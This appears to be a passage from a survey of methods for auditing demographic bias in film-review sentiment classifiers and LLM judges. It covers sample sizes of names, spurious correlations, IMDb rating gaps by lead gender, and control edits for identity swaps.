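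The effects of a name's demographic group and its spelling are hard to separate. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, swapped 60 first names in professional profiles and measured how a search model's ranking scores changed. Kong then tried to predict part of each name's effect from the other 59 names. Race and gender explained 11% of the variation, short letter sequences explained 13%, and both combined explained 19%. Kong concludes that neither result isolates a cause, since names from the same group often share letters.

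A name's unfamiliarity probably explains part of its effect on a model's predictions. It can't explain all of it, given the anger predictions for Moroccan names and the differences between single-token names in An and Rudinger's experiment. How much unfamiliarity contributes in film reviews is unknown.

### How many names it takes to speak of a group

Because each name has its own frequency, spelling and famous bearers, a few names can differ for reasons unrelated to their groups. Testing them in more reviews doesn't help. Suppose that the average scores of names within a group have a standard deviation of $s$, and that chance variation from review to review has a standard deviation of $e$. With $k$ names per group and $R$ reviews per name, the standard error of the gap between two groups is

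$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(s^2 + \frac{e^2}{R}\right)}$$

As $R$ grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, but the first remains. Running ten names through 25,000 reviews produces 250,000 predictions but a sample of only ten names.

If $R$ is large, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $d$ at the usual 5% significance level when

$$k \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

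A gap as large as the spread within groups requires about 16 names per group, and a gap half that size requires about 63. Speer's ConceptNet tutorial compares the variation between four ethnic groups with the variation within them, which gives some idea of the gap to expect. If the 153 names were evenly divided among the groups, the typical gap with the GloVe word vectors was about 0.8 times the spread within groups, which would require around 25 names per group. With the less biased ConceptNet vectors, the gap was about 0.4 times the spread, which would require more than 100 per group.

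A study needs at least 20 to 30 names per group to detect a strong group effect, and considerably more to detect the small effects typical of full film reviews. Few studies have that many. BiasFinder's gender test has 30 names for each gender, but its country test has only one for each combination of gender and country, so it compares individual names rather than nationalities. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has ten names for each combination of race and gender.

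Recent audits of language models often use even fewer names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses three per gender and origin, which it lists as a limitation, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five per combination of race and gender. With five names in each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 1.5 times the spread within groups, which is too wide to detect any of the gaps estimated above. *AgentFairBench* also reports how its results change when each name is left out in turn. This shows whether a result depends on one odd name, but it doesn't make up for having so few names.

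A better safeguard is to include the variation between names in the statistical model, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using five pairs of names for each combination of race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They caution that so few names limit what they can say about individual names, and that the design can't separate race from class.

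Testing a hundred names per group would still show only how a model responds to names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. The size of the apparent bias, and sometimes its direction, depended on the cue. A classifier that treats Latisha and Katie alike may therefore still react to the phrase "a Black actress".

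## Unedited movie reviews and the use of sentiment scores in practice

Swapping names or group words shows how a classifier responds to an edit, but companies mostly run classifiers on unedited reviews. In those reviews, a phrase such as "a Black actress" appears alongside an opinion of a particular film. If those opinions are mostly good or mostly bad, a classifier can learn to associate the phrase with that sentiment during training. Even without that association, its predictions can differ between groups because the reviews themselves differ.

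### Words that go with good and bad reviews

Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" for a word that predicts a label without being a reason for it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, which supplied the examples of Spielberg and Seagal, proposes a way to find such words. It starts with the 366 words that most influence a simple classifier on 10,662 film-review sentences. (The paper calls these data IMDB, but they appear to be the Rotten Tomatoes excerpts behind SST-2.) For each sentence $s$ that contains a word $w$, it finds the most similar context without that word, $s^*$, and averages the difference in labels over the $N$ sentences:

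$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. A positive sentence with "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing", so the pair adds 2 to the sum. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", and both sentences are positive, so the pair adds nothing. Close matches are often missing, so the method also accounts for match quality. After training on 200 to 300 hand-labelled words, it ranked a spurious word above a genuine one 66 to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset.

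None of the film words in the paper's examples names a demographic group. The same is true of *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), which also uses Spielberg as an example and compares datasets to find words that matter in only one of them. This comparison works for a director's name, which rarely comes up in restaurant reviews, but it would work less well for "black" or "Muslim" if the word had the same slant in both datasets.

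For *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021), two students sorted influential words from 2,500 IMDB reviews and marked 166 as spurious. The paper tests fairness to men and women only on law school admissions, not film reviews. Nobody seems to have published a simple count of how often IMDB reviews containing each identity word are positive. The nearest substitute is a word-vector study by Mishra, Mishra and Rathee, which examined associations between gender words and favourable attributes.

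Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the label by itself in a complex language task, since even "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They also show that realistic datasets depart further from this ideal as they grow. In a set of 25,000 training reviews, "she" and "Korean" are unlikely to be exactly as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the useful question is how large the difference is and whether classifiers use it.

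Eshuijs and colleagues varied how often their planted actors appeared. An actor who appeared in about 25 training excerpts (0.1%) had a clear effect on GPT-2. Even when only 80% of those excerpts fitted the planted association, accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on test excerpts that contradicted it. When an actor appeared in 1% of the training excerpts, the model got every contradicting test excerpt wrong. IMDB allows up to 30 reviews per film, so one acclaimed film could give its star about 25 mostly positive mentions. A model could likewise learn an association for a rarely mentioned nationality from one or two films, although the effect would probably be weaker in full reviews.

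Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a few attention heads in GPT-2, components that move information between words, responded to the planted actor names and shifted the prediction towards a label before the model had processed the whole text. Switching those heads off cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. It is unknown whether group words in ordinary reviews affect predictions through similar heads.

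### A correlation the classifier may not use

A word can predict the label in the data without affecting the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for this in *UNMASK*. They have a language model propose word patterns, check which ones go with a label, and then edit each pattern out of the text without changing its correct label. If the classifier's probability for that label falls, they conclude that it relied on the pattern.

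In both SST-2 and IMDB, the ten patterns found had odds ratios averaging about 5, meaning that the odds of the associated label were about five times as high when the pattern was present. Five of the patterns could be tested on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. Removing them lowered BERT's probability by an average of only 0.0026 on SST-2 and 0.0067 on IMDB, and none of the effects was significant.

These were sentiment words, not identity words. Ravuru and Srivastava offer this as the explanation, since sentiment words express what the label records. The test may also have been unable to find an effect. An edit that preserves the sentiment of "a superb film" has to replace "superb" with other praise, and the classifier can rely on that instead. The result therefore doesn't rule out that BERT responds to "she" or "Korean" in the same reviews.

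The same procedure gave a very different result on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity. Six of the ten patterns it found there contained identity words, and BERT relied on them. The comments are also annotated for eight identities, which allows a direct comparison of errors. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% of those in its worst combination of identity and label.

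Nobody appears to have done an equivalent audit of IMDB by sorting the unedited test reviews by the groups they mention and comparing a classifier's errors across those groups. This is true of both the fine-tuned models of 2018 to 2021 and the prompted models of 2026. One obstacle is that IMDB has no identity annotations. A word list could stand in for them, but it would produce false matches, since "black" in a film review often refers to black comedy.

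### Why a gap in predictions proves little

Without such an audit, counting how often a classifier gives positive labels to reviews that mention each group can mislead, because the reviews themselves may differ in sentiment. Suppose that 1,000 reviews mention group A and 1,000 mention group B, and that 40% and 60% of them, respectively, are positive. If the classifier labels 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones as positive, whichever group they mention, it will give positive labels to 420 reviews that mention A and 580 that mention B.

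| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 400 | 600 |
| Positive reviews labelled positive | 360 | 540 |
| Negative reviews labelled positive | 60 | 40 |
| All reviews labelled positive | 420 (42%) | 580 (58%) |
| Share of positive labels that are right | 86% | 93% |

The classifier labels 58% of group B's reviews positive and only 42% of group A's, although its error rates are identical. In general, if a share $\pi$ of a group's reviews are positive, and the classifier catches a share $h$ of the positive reviews and wrongly passes a share $w$ of the negative ones, the share it labels positive is

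$$q = w + (h - w)\,\pi$$

If the classifier has the same error rates for both groups, the gap in its predictions is $(h-w)$ times the gap in the reviews. Here the predicted gap is 0.8 × 20 = 16 percentage points, so the classifier understates the difference between the groups.

The last row of the table shows that a positive label is more likely to be right for group B, but only because more of group B's reviews are positive. Someone who checked only the reviews labelled positive would find twice as many mistakes per hundred for group A and might wrongly conclude that the classifier works less well on that group's reviews.

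Equal rates of positive predictions prove just as little. Suppose a second classifier correctly labels 95% of group A's positive reviews and wrongly labels 20% of its negative ones as positive, while for group B the figures are 80% and 5%. It labels 500 reviews positive in each group, but group B's positive reviews are four times as likely to be labelled negative.

An audit therefore has to compare errors separately for positive and negative reviews, which takes a lot of reviews. If 500 test reviews mention each group and half of them are positive, each error rate rests on 250 reviews. With an error rate of about 10%, the 95% margin on the difference between groups is

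$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{250}} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 percentage points. For a group that IMDB reviewers seldom mention, the dataset could reveal only a large disparity. Even a large one would be open to more than one reading, because an error here is a disagreement with the reviewer's stars, and those may not be neutral themselves.

### Ratings from men and women

In *Status and consensus*, Stroube and Waguespack (2024) examined 383 million IMDb ratings of 4,012 films released in American cinemas from 1992 to 2018. Films with a female lead averaged 6.39 out of 10, compared with 6.61 for films with a male lead. Both male and female raters gave female-led films lower scores, but the gap was substantially larger among men, who supplied 308 million of the ratings. Men also disagreed more about female-led films than about male-led ones.

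The raw averages compare different films. Studios may offer women weaker scripts or cast them in genres that raters like less. *Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes* (Aguiar) partly accounts for this by adjusting for genre, studio, year and other features, and by using professional critics as a comparison. On a scale from 10 to 100, critics rated female-led films about 1 point higher than similar male-led ones, while IMDb users rated them 2.55 points lower, or about a quarter of a star on IMDb's own scale. The gap among users shrinks to 0.88 points if "female" films are defined as those that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two women in a film to talk to each other about something other than a man.

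Critics and the public may want different things from a film, so the comparison doesn't prove prejudice. Stroube and Waguespack's experiment is better evidence. They had ChatGPT write descriptions of fictional films and varied the lead's gender at random, then asked 804 people to rate them. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Are female-led films judged more harshly by audiences?* (2024), men gave lower ratings to films with female leads, while the lead's gender made no difference to women's ratings. Script, budget and performance can't explain that difference, but rating a short description is not much like rating a film.

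Some of the website's pattern probably comes from who chooses to rate films. In Aguiar's data, men supply an average of 79% of a film's ratings, and the female share rises from 18% for male-led films to 25.6% for female-led ones. Women on IMDb tend to give slightly higher scores than men, according to both *IMDb data from Two Generations, from 1979 to 2019* (2020) and Stephen Follows' *Do male and female critics judge films differently?* These higher scores don't necessarily mean that women enjoy films more. *Why do women hold back on sharing dissatisfaction online?* describes experiments in which dissatisfied women were less willing than dissatisfied men to post a review, while satisfied men and women were about equally willing.

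The mix of raters can change an average score considerably when opinions diverge. TheWrap's *Men Hate TV Shows Aimed at Women, Study Says* reports that women gave the television series *Sex and the City* an average of 8.1 and men 5.8. Women made up 60% of the raters, and the published average was 7.0. If men had made up 79%, as they do for the average film, the same ratings from each group would have produced an average of about 6.3.

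Deliberate one-star ratings have attracted the most attention. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, describes a spike of them for *Barbie* and quotes Waguespack calling an average that they drag down "pretty misleading". They seem to explain only part of the gap, though. In Aguiar's estimates, female-led films get 0.91 percentage points more one-star ratings from users. Even if every one of those raters would otherwise have given 10 stars, the average would fall by

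$$0.0091 \times 9 \approx 0.08$$

stars, a third of the quarter-star gap. Most of it must come from less extreme ratings.

It is hard to say how much of this is present in the IMDB review dataset. All these figures describe ratings, most of which come without a written review, and Aguiar notes that IMDb doesn't show the gender of people who write reviews. The labelled data also leaves out reviews with 5 or 6 stars, so a small penalty can change which reviews are included. If a man gives a film 6 stars instead of 7 because of its heroine, his review is dropped from the labelled data rather than counted as negative. If he gives it 4 stars instead of 5, he adds a negative review that would otherwise have been left out.

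If reviewers give fewer stars to films with female leads while writing much the same text, a classifier that learns to score those reviews lower will agree with the labels more often. In an audit of errors, that prejudice would count as accuracy. Swapping names or genders in the reviews avoids this problem because it needs no labels.

### Whose reading of a review is right

SST-2's labels come from readers' judgements rather than the reviewer's star rating, but readers may disagree with each other. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected new labels for 263 of its sentences from six groups of annotators: Black, Latino and white people, each divided into those under 36 and those over 37. One person from each group labelled each sentence and marked the words that supported their choice. The 156 annotators labelled about ten sentences each.

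All six annotators chose the same label for 152 of the 263 sentences, or 58%. SST-2 labels all 263 as either positive or negative, so for each of the other 42%, at least one annotator would have marked a classifier wrong for predicting the SST-2 label. Some of the disagreement probably came from the annotators' option to answer "neutral".

It is less clear that the disagreement has to do with age or ethnicity. With one person per group for each sentence, a difference between groups looks the same as a difference between two individuals. Suppose that every annotator, regardless of group, had an independent 91% chance of giving a sentence its usual label. All six would then agree on about

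$$0.91^6 \approx 0.57$$

of the sentences, nearly the observed share. Asking several people from each group about the same sentence would show whether members of a group agree more with each other than with outsiders.

The main interest of Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues is in the reasons. They fine-tuned 16 models and used two methods to estimate which words had most influenced each prediction, then compared those words with the ones people had marked. For this they used only the sentences on which all six annotators agreed. If $P_i$ is the share of the model's words in sentence $i$ that the person also marked, and $R_i$ is the share of the person's words that the model also used, the agreement over $n$ sentences is

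$$\text{token-}F_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}$$

The words the models relied on generally matched those chosen by older and white annotators best. On the film reviews, however, they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. A model that agreed with a group's labels did not necessarily match its reasons. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a model can be equally accurate for everyone but "right for the right reasons" only according to some people.

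The scores warrant caution. Agreement averaged 0.29 over the 16 models, with a gap of about 0.05 between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. On SST-2, people marked about 30% of the words in a sentence, and the researchers selected a similar share for the model. Picking that many words at random would also give an agreement of about 0.3. A group that marked more words would score higher by chance, so the 0.05 gap could partly reflect differences in how many words people marked.

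Many people the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as white in the survey. The researchers replaced them, which made the groups more distinct in the study than they are in the population.

For an audit of film-review classifiers, the disagreement over labels matters more than the comparison of reasons. Many short excerpts have no single reading that a varied group of people would accept, so a difference in error rates on them may only reflect whose reading the dataset adopted. Full IMDB reviews are presumably clearer, but nobody seems to have repeated the study with them.

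### Classifiers that score other models' writing

Researchers also use sentiment classifiers to test whether a language model writes less favourably about some groups. They give the model prompts that mention different groups and score its output with the classifier, so any bias in the classifier affects the results.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is an early example of using sentiment scores to compare text about different races. The researchers generated 800 texts from each prompt, such as "The ___ man was very" with a racial term in the blank. They then used a dictionary of word scores to rate the sentiment of words that occurred unusually often with each race. They warn that a text about slavery will contain negative words, which lower the score of the group it discusses even if the text is sympathetic.

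*Scaling Language Models* (2021) scored the sentiment of longer passages that DeepMind's model Gopher wrote from prompts about occupations, countries, races and religions. Texts about "White" people had low sentiment, while texts from the same prompts with no racial term were slightly positive. The researchers concluded that the choice of groups and terms strongly affects the findings. Kohankhaki and colleagues later found a similar oddity in film-review classifiers, so the low score for "White" could have come from Gopher's writing, the scoring, or both.

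Both models are now outdated, but the practice continues. In *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 a set of 4,700 questions, such as how a person's religion and occupation had influenced their worldview. They changed the identity words, labeled the replies with fine-tuned BERT models, and counted a change of sentiment or tone as a fairness fault. Most of their 17 kinds of edit each produced a few hundred sentiment faults and around 2,000 tone faults. Tone faults were presumably more common because tone has more possible labels, including happy, sad and angry.

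The replies often repeat the identity words. One printed answer from GPT-4 discusses what "a Hispanic, widowed lawyer" might think about life. A scorer that is sensitive to "Hispanic" or "widowed" would score this reply differently from one that was identical except for those words. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their BERT models "may still carry biases", but don't measure those biases.

*Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design with 500 prompts and also reports no check of the scorer. Its fault rates reach 0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for Llama 3. Some of the edits have little to do with fairness. One kind is meant to add an identity word, but the printed example only changes "customer service" to "the customer service representative" and moves an adverb. Paraphrases that leave every identity word in place also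 count as fairness tests, so the totals include ordinary sensitivity to wording.

The rates also depend on how the prompts were made. In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) tested GPT-4 and found tone faults in 73% of cases with their own prompts, 54% with fixed templates and 39% with prompts from an older tool.

### Separating the text from the scorer

Let $s$ be the sentiment that careful readers find in a text and $f$ the classifier's score. For groups $A$ and $B$, with bars for averages, the measured gap splits into two parts:

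$$\underbrace{\bar f_B - \bar f_A}_{\text{measured gap}} = \underbrace{\bar s_B - \bar s_A}_{\text{gap in the texts}} + \underbrace{(\bar f_B - \bar s_B) - (\bar f_A - \bar s_A)}_{\text{gap added by the scorer}}$$

Suppose a language model writes 500 short film synopses about characters from each group, and both readers and a classifier score them from 0 to 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
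| Readers' average | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Classifier's average | 0.72 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Added by the classifier | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

A study that reported only the classifier's scores would make the language model look three times as biased as the readers found it. Classifier error can also hide bias. If the classifier had added +0.04 instead of −0.08, the measured gap would have been zero and the language model would have passed.

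The added gap can arise without any reaction to identity words. In the earlier example, a classifier with the same error rates for both groups reduced a gap of 20 points to 16, so the added gap was −4 points. To measure the effect of the words themselves, a researcher can swap the identity words between the two groups' finished synopses and score them again. If group B's synopses score 0.07 higher with group A's words, the scorer's reaction to those words explains most of the added gap.

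Using a second classifier is a common but weaker safeguard. *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?* (2024) scored language models' answers about nationalities, religions and races with more than one classifier and compared the results with social surveys. For nationalities, the correlations were usually above 0.3 regardless of the classifier. The language models may have absorbed public attitudes, but classifiers trained on similar text could also have learned to score unpopular nationalities lower, in which case even neutral answers would correlate with the surveys. For races, there were only 12 data points, and most correlations were not significant.

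Readers' judgments are also an imperfect standard, as the disagreements over SST-2 suggest. A real difference in sentiment between texts does not necessarily mean the model that wrote them is prejudiced, since an accurate synopsis of a film about slavery will be grim.

### Harm in recommendation and market analysis

No published case seems to show that a film lost viewers, a performer lost a job or a company lost money because a name or group word changed a sentiment classifier's score. Showing this would require evidence that a classifier in use shifts its scores in response to such words, that a recommendation system or market report relies on those scores, and that some decision would have been different without the shift. The published tests provide only the first kind of evidence.

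The rest is conjecture, though some of it is plausible. One example is Géron's suspicion about financial analysts using DistilBERT. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* gives a hypothetical case in which Spielberg makes a bad film and a classifier labels its reviews as positive because they contain his name. Neither source reports that its example actually happened.

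Stroube and Waguespack studied box-office revenue using human ratings rather than a sentiment classifier. Among films with middling ratings, having a female lead was correlated with moderately lower revenue at the major studios and higher revenue at independent ones.

Rough calculations suggest where harm from a classifier would be more likely. Suppose that a streaming service ranks films by the average sentiment score of their reviews, and that its classifier scores female-led films 0.003 lower, about the average signed shift in Jentzsch and Turan's experiment. Scores of full reviews cluster near 0 and 1, so their standard deviation might be 0.45. With 1,000 reviews, a film's average is then uncertain by

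$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

which is almost five times the shift. A film would need about 22,500 reviews before the two were equal. The shift could still decide a near tie, and it would always favour the same side, but few rankings would change because of it.

Suppose, however, that a distributor monitors short social media posts before a release, and a fifth of them mention where the film was shot without giving an opinion. If changing the country moves the score of each of those posts by 0.81, as it did between France and Afghanistan in DistilBERT, the film's average would differ by 0.16 depending on the country, easily enough to affect a marketing decision. A distributor could check for this by swapping the country names in its own archive of posts and seeing whether its forecasts change.

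## Separating the protected attribute from the rest of the edit

Nearly any edit to a text moves a classifier's score a little, so a distributor who swaps the country names in an archive of posts will almost certainly see some scores change, whether or not the classifier responds to nationality. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests on airline tweets, for example, replacing neutral words caused more failures than changing a person's name. A shift after an identity swap is evidence that the classifier responds to identity only if it is larger than the shift after a control edit, or goes in a different direction.

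Let $x_i$ be a review, $x_i'$ the same review after an identity swap, and $x_i''$ the review after a control edit. Over $N$ reviews, the two comparisons are

$$\text{excess size} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|f(x_i') - f(x_i)| - |f(x_i'') - f(x_i)|\Big)$$

$$\text{excess direction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(x_i') - f(x_i'')\Big)$$

The original score cancels out of the second formula. The two results can disagree. Suppose changing "film" to "movie" raises half of the scores by 0.02 and lowers the other half by 0.02, while changing "he" to "she" lowers all of them by 0.02. The excess size is zero but the excess direction is −0.02, so measuring only size would miss a bias that affects every review.

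### A control edit of the same size

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues explain the problem in terms of causal inference. A drug trial can ignore the difference between tablets and capsules if both have the same effect. Tests that swap identity words similarly assume that different ways of changing a person's gender in a text have the same effect. A tester can change the pronouns, change the name or insert the word "female", but each edit also changes the rhythm, grammar and rarity of the wording, so the tester sees only the combined effect of the gender change and these other changes.

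Yang and colleagues test whether the identity swap as a whole has a larger effect than an edit meant to preserve the meaning, without trying to separate the swap's parts. Their main control is a paraphrase by GPT-5.2 that changes the same share of the text's tokens as the swap, to within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts falls within that range, they use the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the swap. As a second, simpler control, they add an irrelevant sentence to the start of the text.

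Matching the control to the demographic edit in size matters because larger edits change more answers. When the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A control that rewrites half of a film review would make almost any name swap look harmless. Jentzsch and Turan's longest list can change dozens of words in a review, so a one-word control would make an edit like that look more harmful than it is.

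To measure size, they prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence to the flip rate. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

This measure is 0 when the predicted probabilities don't change and 1 when all the probability moves from one label to another. It registers a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 even though the predicted label stays the same. In simulations, it detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

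### Medical questions and biographies

None of their experiments used movie reviews. The first used 919 diagnosis questions from a medical exam, chosen so that the patient's gender should make no difference to the answer. They tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, matched paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
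| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

For the smaller model, the difference comes to about seven questions. Rewording a sentence changes the diagnosis about as often as changing the patient's gender, so a reader who saw only the 14.9% might wrongly conclude that gender decides one diagnosis in seven. The larger model responded slightly more to gender than to paraphrasing, a result that is not in the paper's abstract.

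They then reanalysed part of MedPerturb, a study of 100 patient descriptions that had found language models sensitive to gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, such as whether to visit a clinic. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") or added expressive language such as exclamations. The four kinds of edit, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for expressive language in the smaller model.

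Half of those 120 tests were about style, so the figure is weaker evidence about demographic bias than it seems. None of the 60 gender tests was significant, but they used only 100 patients. If two independent edits each changed 10% of the answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 8 percentage points, and correcting for multiple testing makes the threshold for significance stricter. The tests could easily have missed a modest gender effect. Paraphrases can also change the meaning by accident, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, which inflates the rate of changed answers in the control and makes a real effect harder to detect.

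The method does detect strong effects. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer to "Is this patient male?" in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one. Adding a year to the patient's age made almost no difference.

They also drew ten answers to every prompt to measure how much the model's answers vary by chance. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded this variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the control may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2, but repeated runs of an unedited review are clearly a weaker safeguard than a control edit.

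The biographies gave a very different result. They took 4,472 biographies, half of professors and half of nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and asked two Qwen3 models for the person's profession. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. They estimated $\beta$ in

$$g(x_i') - g(x_i'') = \beta\,d_i + \text{error}$$

where $g$ is the log-odds of "professor". The estimate was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger, and chance is not a plausible explanation for either. Turning a man into a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6.

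Yet the gender swap changed the label in only 0.6 to 0.7% more biographies than the paraphrase did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely moved a biography across the threshold. In a film-review classifier, the same bias would lower the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.38 for a lukewarm review and from 0.98 to 0.97 for a review with a logit of 4. Most IMDB reviews are far from lukewarm, so such a classifier could have a low flip rate there and look nearly unbiased.

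Comparing only the sizes of effects can also hide their direction, and this may have happened in one of their own reanalyses. They used 70 decisions from DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. Neither this nor any of the 13 other demographic comparisons significantly exceeded the matched paraphrases, and they conclude that the effect is indistinguishable from general sensitivity. But the measures they used here ignore which answer becomes more likely. If the paraphrases moved the answers just as far but in no common direction, these tests would miss a consistent preference. A signed comparison would settle this, but they report none for this dataset.

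### Averaging a swap over neighbouring sentences

Control edits guard against mistaking a model's sensitivity to edits in general for bias. Another problem is that when only a few test sentences contain the identity word, swapping it may have an unusual effect in those sentences. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by testing the swap in many sentences similar to the originals.

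A language model hides one word of a sentence at a time and proposes up to 20 natural replacements for it. Repeating this produces a neighbourhood of sentences that differ from the original in at most $k$ words. These neighbours need not mean the same as the original, because the comparison is always between a neighbour and its own swapped version. If $X$ is the set of test sentences, $p$ a pair of words such as "he" and "she", and $x \oplus p$ the sentence after the swap, the bias is

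$$B_{p,k} = \underset{x \,\in\, \text{Neighbour}_k(X)}{\mathbb{E}}\big[f(x \oplus p) - f(x)\big]$$

When $k = 0$, this is the mean signed shift on the original sentences. With the male word first, a positive value means the female version scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, trained on SST-2. To see whether it could reveal hidden bias, they kept only cases where the swap moved the score by less than 0.005. That left 34 sentences, from which they built 2,317,635 neighbours by changing up to three words. Among these neighbours, most of the gender pairs showed a noticeable shift in favour of the female word, as they had in the full test set. Training on gender-swapped copies of the data reduced this preference. Most of Jentzsch and Turan's classifiers had the opposite preference, another sign that the direction depends on the model.

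For "actor" and "actress", the filtered set had two sentences and the neighbourhood had 141,780. The average shift was slightly negative in the two originals and positive in the neighbourhood. In one of the originals, the reviewer complains about the plot and about a lead actor "who is out of their depth". The classifier gave this sentence about a 95% probability of being negative with either word. In one neighbour, the lead "operates regardless of their depth", and changing "actor" to "actress" lowered the probability of a negative label from 70% to 52%.

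The flattening of the sigmoid explains part of the contrast between these two sentences. However, the logit moved by about 0.8 in the neighbour and by at most 0.1 in the original, so the word's effect also depends on its context, which is a good reason to test a swap in many contexts. But all 141,780 variants come from two sentences, and another pair of originals might have produced a different average.

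Averaging also can't remove the effect of a word's second meaning. Changing "gay" to "straight" made the predictions more negative, the reverse of the pattern in toxicity models. Zhang and colleagues found "straight" in 71 negative training examples and 18 positive ones. This was largely because reviewers use "straight to video" as an insult, and the classifier had learned that association.

The formula works just as well for control words, although they didn't use it that way. They did search the neighbourhoods for sentences in which substituting a synonym, such as "movie" for "film", changes the label. For a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, they found such a sentence near 98.7% of the excerpts, after changing 1.4 other words on average. A deliberate search provides little evidence of how often ordinary edits change labels, but evidently no synonym is guaranteed to leave the label unchanged.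 Calculating $B_{p,k}$ for "film" and "movie" in the same neighbourhoods as "he" and "she" would provide the missing baseline.

### Errors that push in one direction

The effects of meaningless edits do not always cancel out in a signed mean. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, which tested language models as judges of biased text. In a typical item, two employees work a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge model classifies another model's reply as supporting the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then damaged the spelling or punctuation of the replies and had the judge classify them again.

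The table shows what happened to 3,822 replies when they put typing errors in about 30% of the words.

| Judge | Changed from neither to a named person | Changed from a named person to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama had judged 55% of the clean replies neutral and 45% in favour of someone, a split too even to explain the imbalance in the first row. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge has to follow the whole reply to reach a neutral verdict but can pick a person from a surviving fragment. They didn't have human readers check that the damaged replies kept their meaning, or test whether the judge picked the person a stereotype would suggest. The imbalance is hard to dispute for Llama and Qwen, but GPT-5.4's is small enough that it could be chance.

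These judges rated bias, not sentiment, but sentiment classifiers could also make one-sided errors. If the texts about one group contain more misspellings, a fragile classifier could score the groups differently for reasons unrelated to identity words. A clumsy swap that produces "I liked his" also adds noise, and it might push reviews towards negative whichever gender it introduces. Barriere and Cifuentes similarly found that inserting names lowered the sentiment of tweets for every country, including the United States. A lopsided count of label changes therefore has to be compared with the count for control edits rather than with an even split, since the control edits may be lopsided too.

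The 3,822 items in Ryu and colleagues' study come from 42 questions filled with different names, so a few odd questions could have produced the whole imbalance. Most film-review studies ignore this problem, but Ryu and colleagues counted again by question, this time with several kinds of noise combined. For Llama, changes towards a named person were the more common kind in 41 of the 42 questions, with one tie. The equivalent check for BiasFinder's pairs would count each review once, however many versions of it the program creates.

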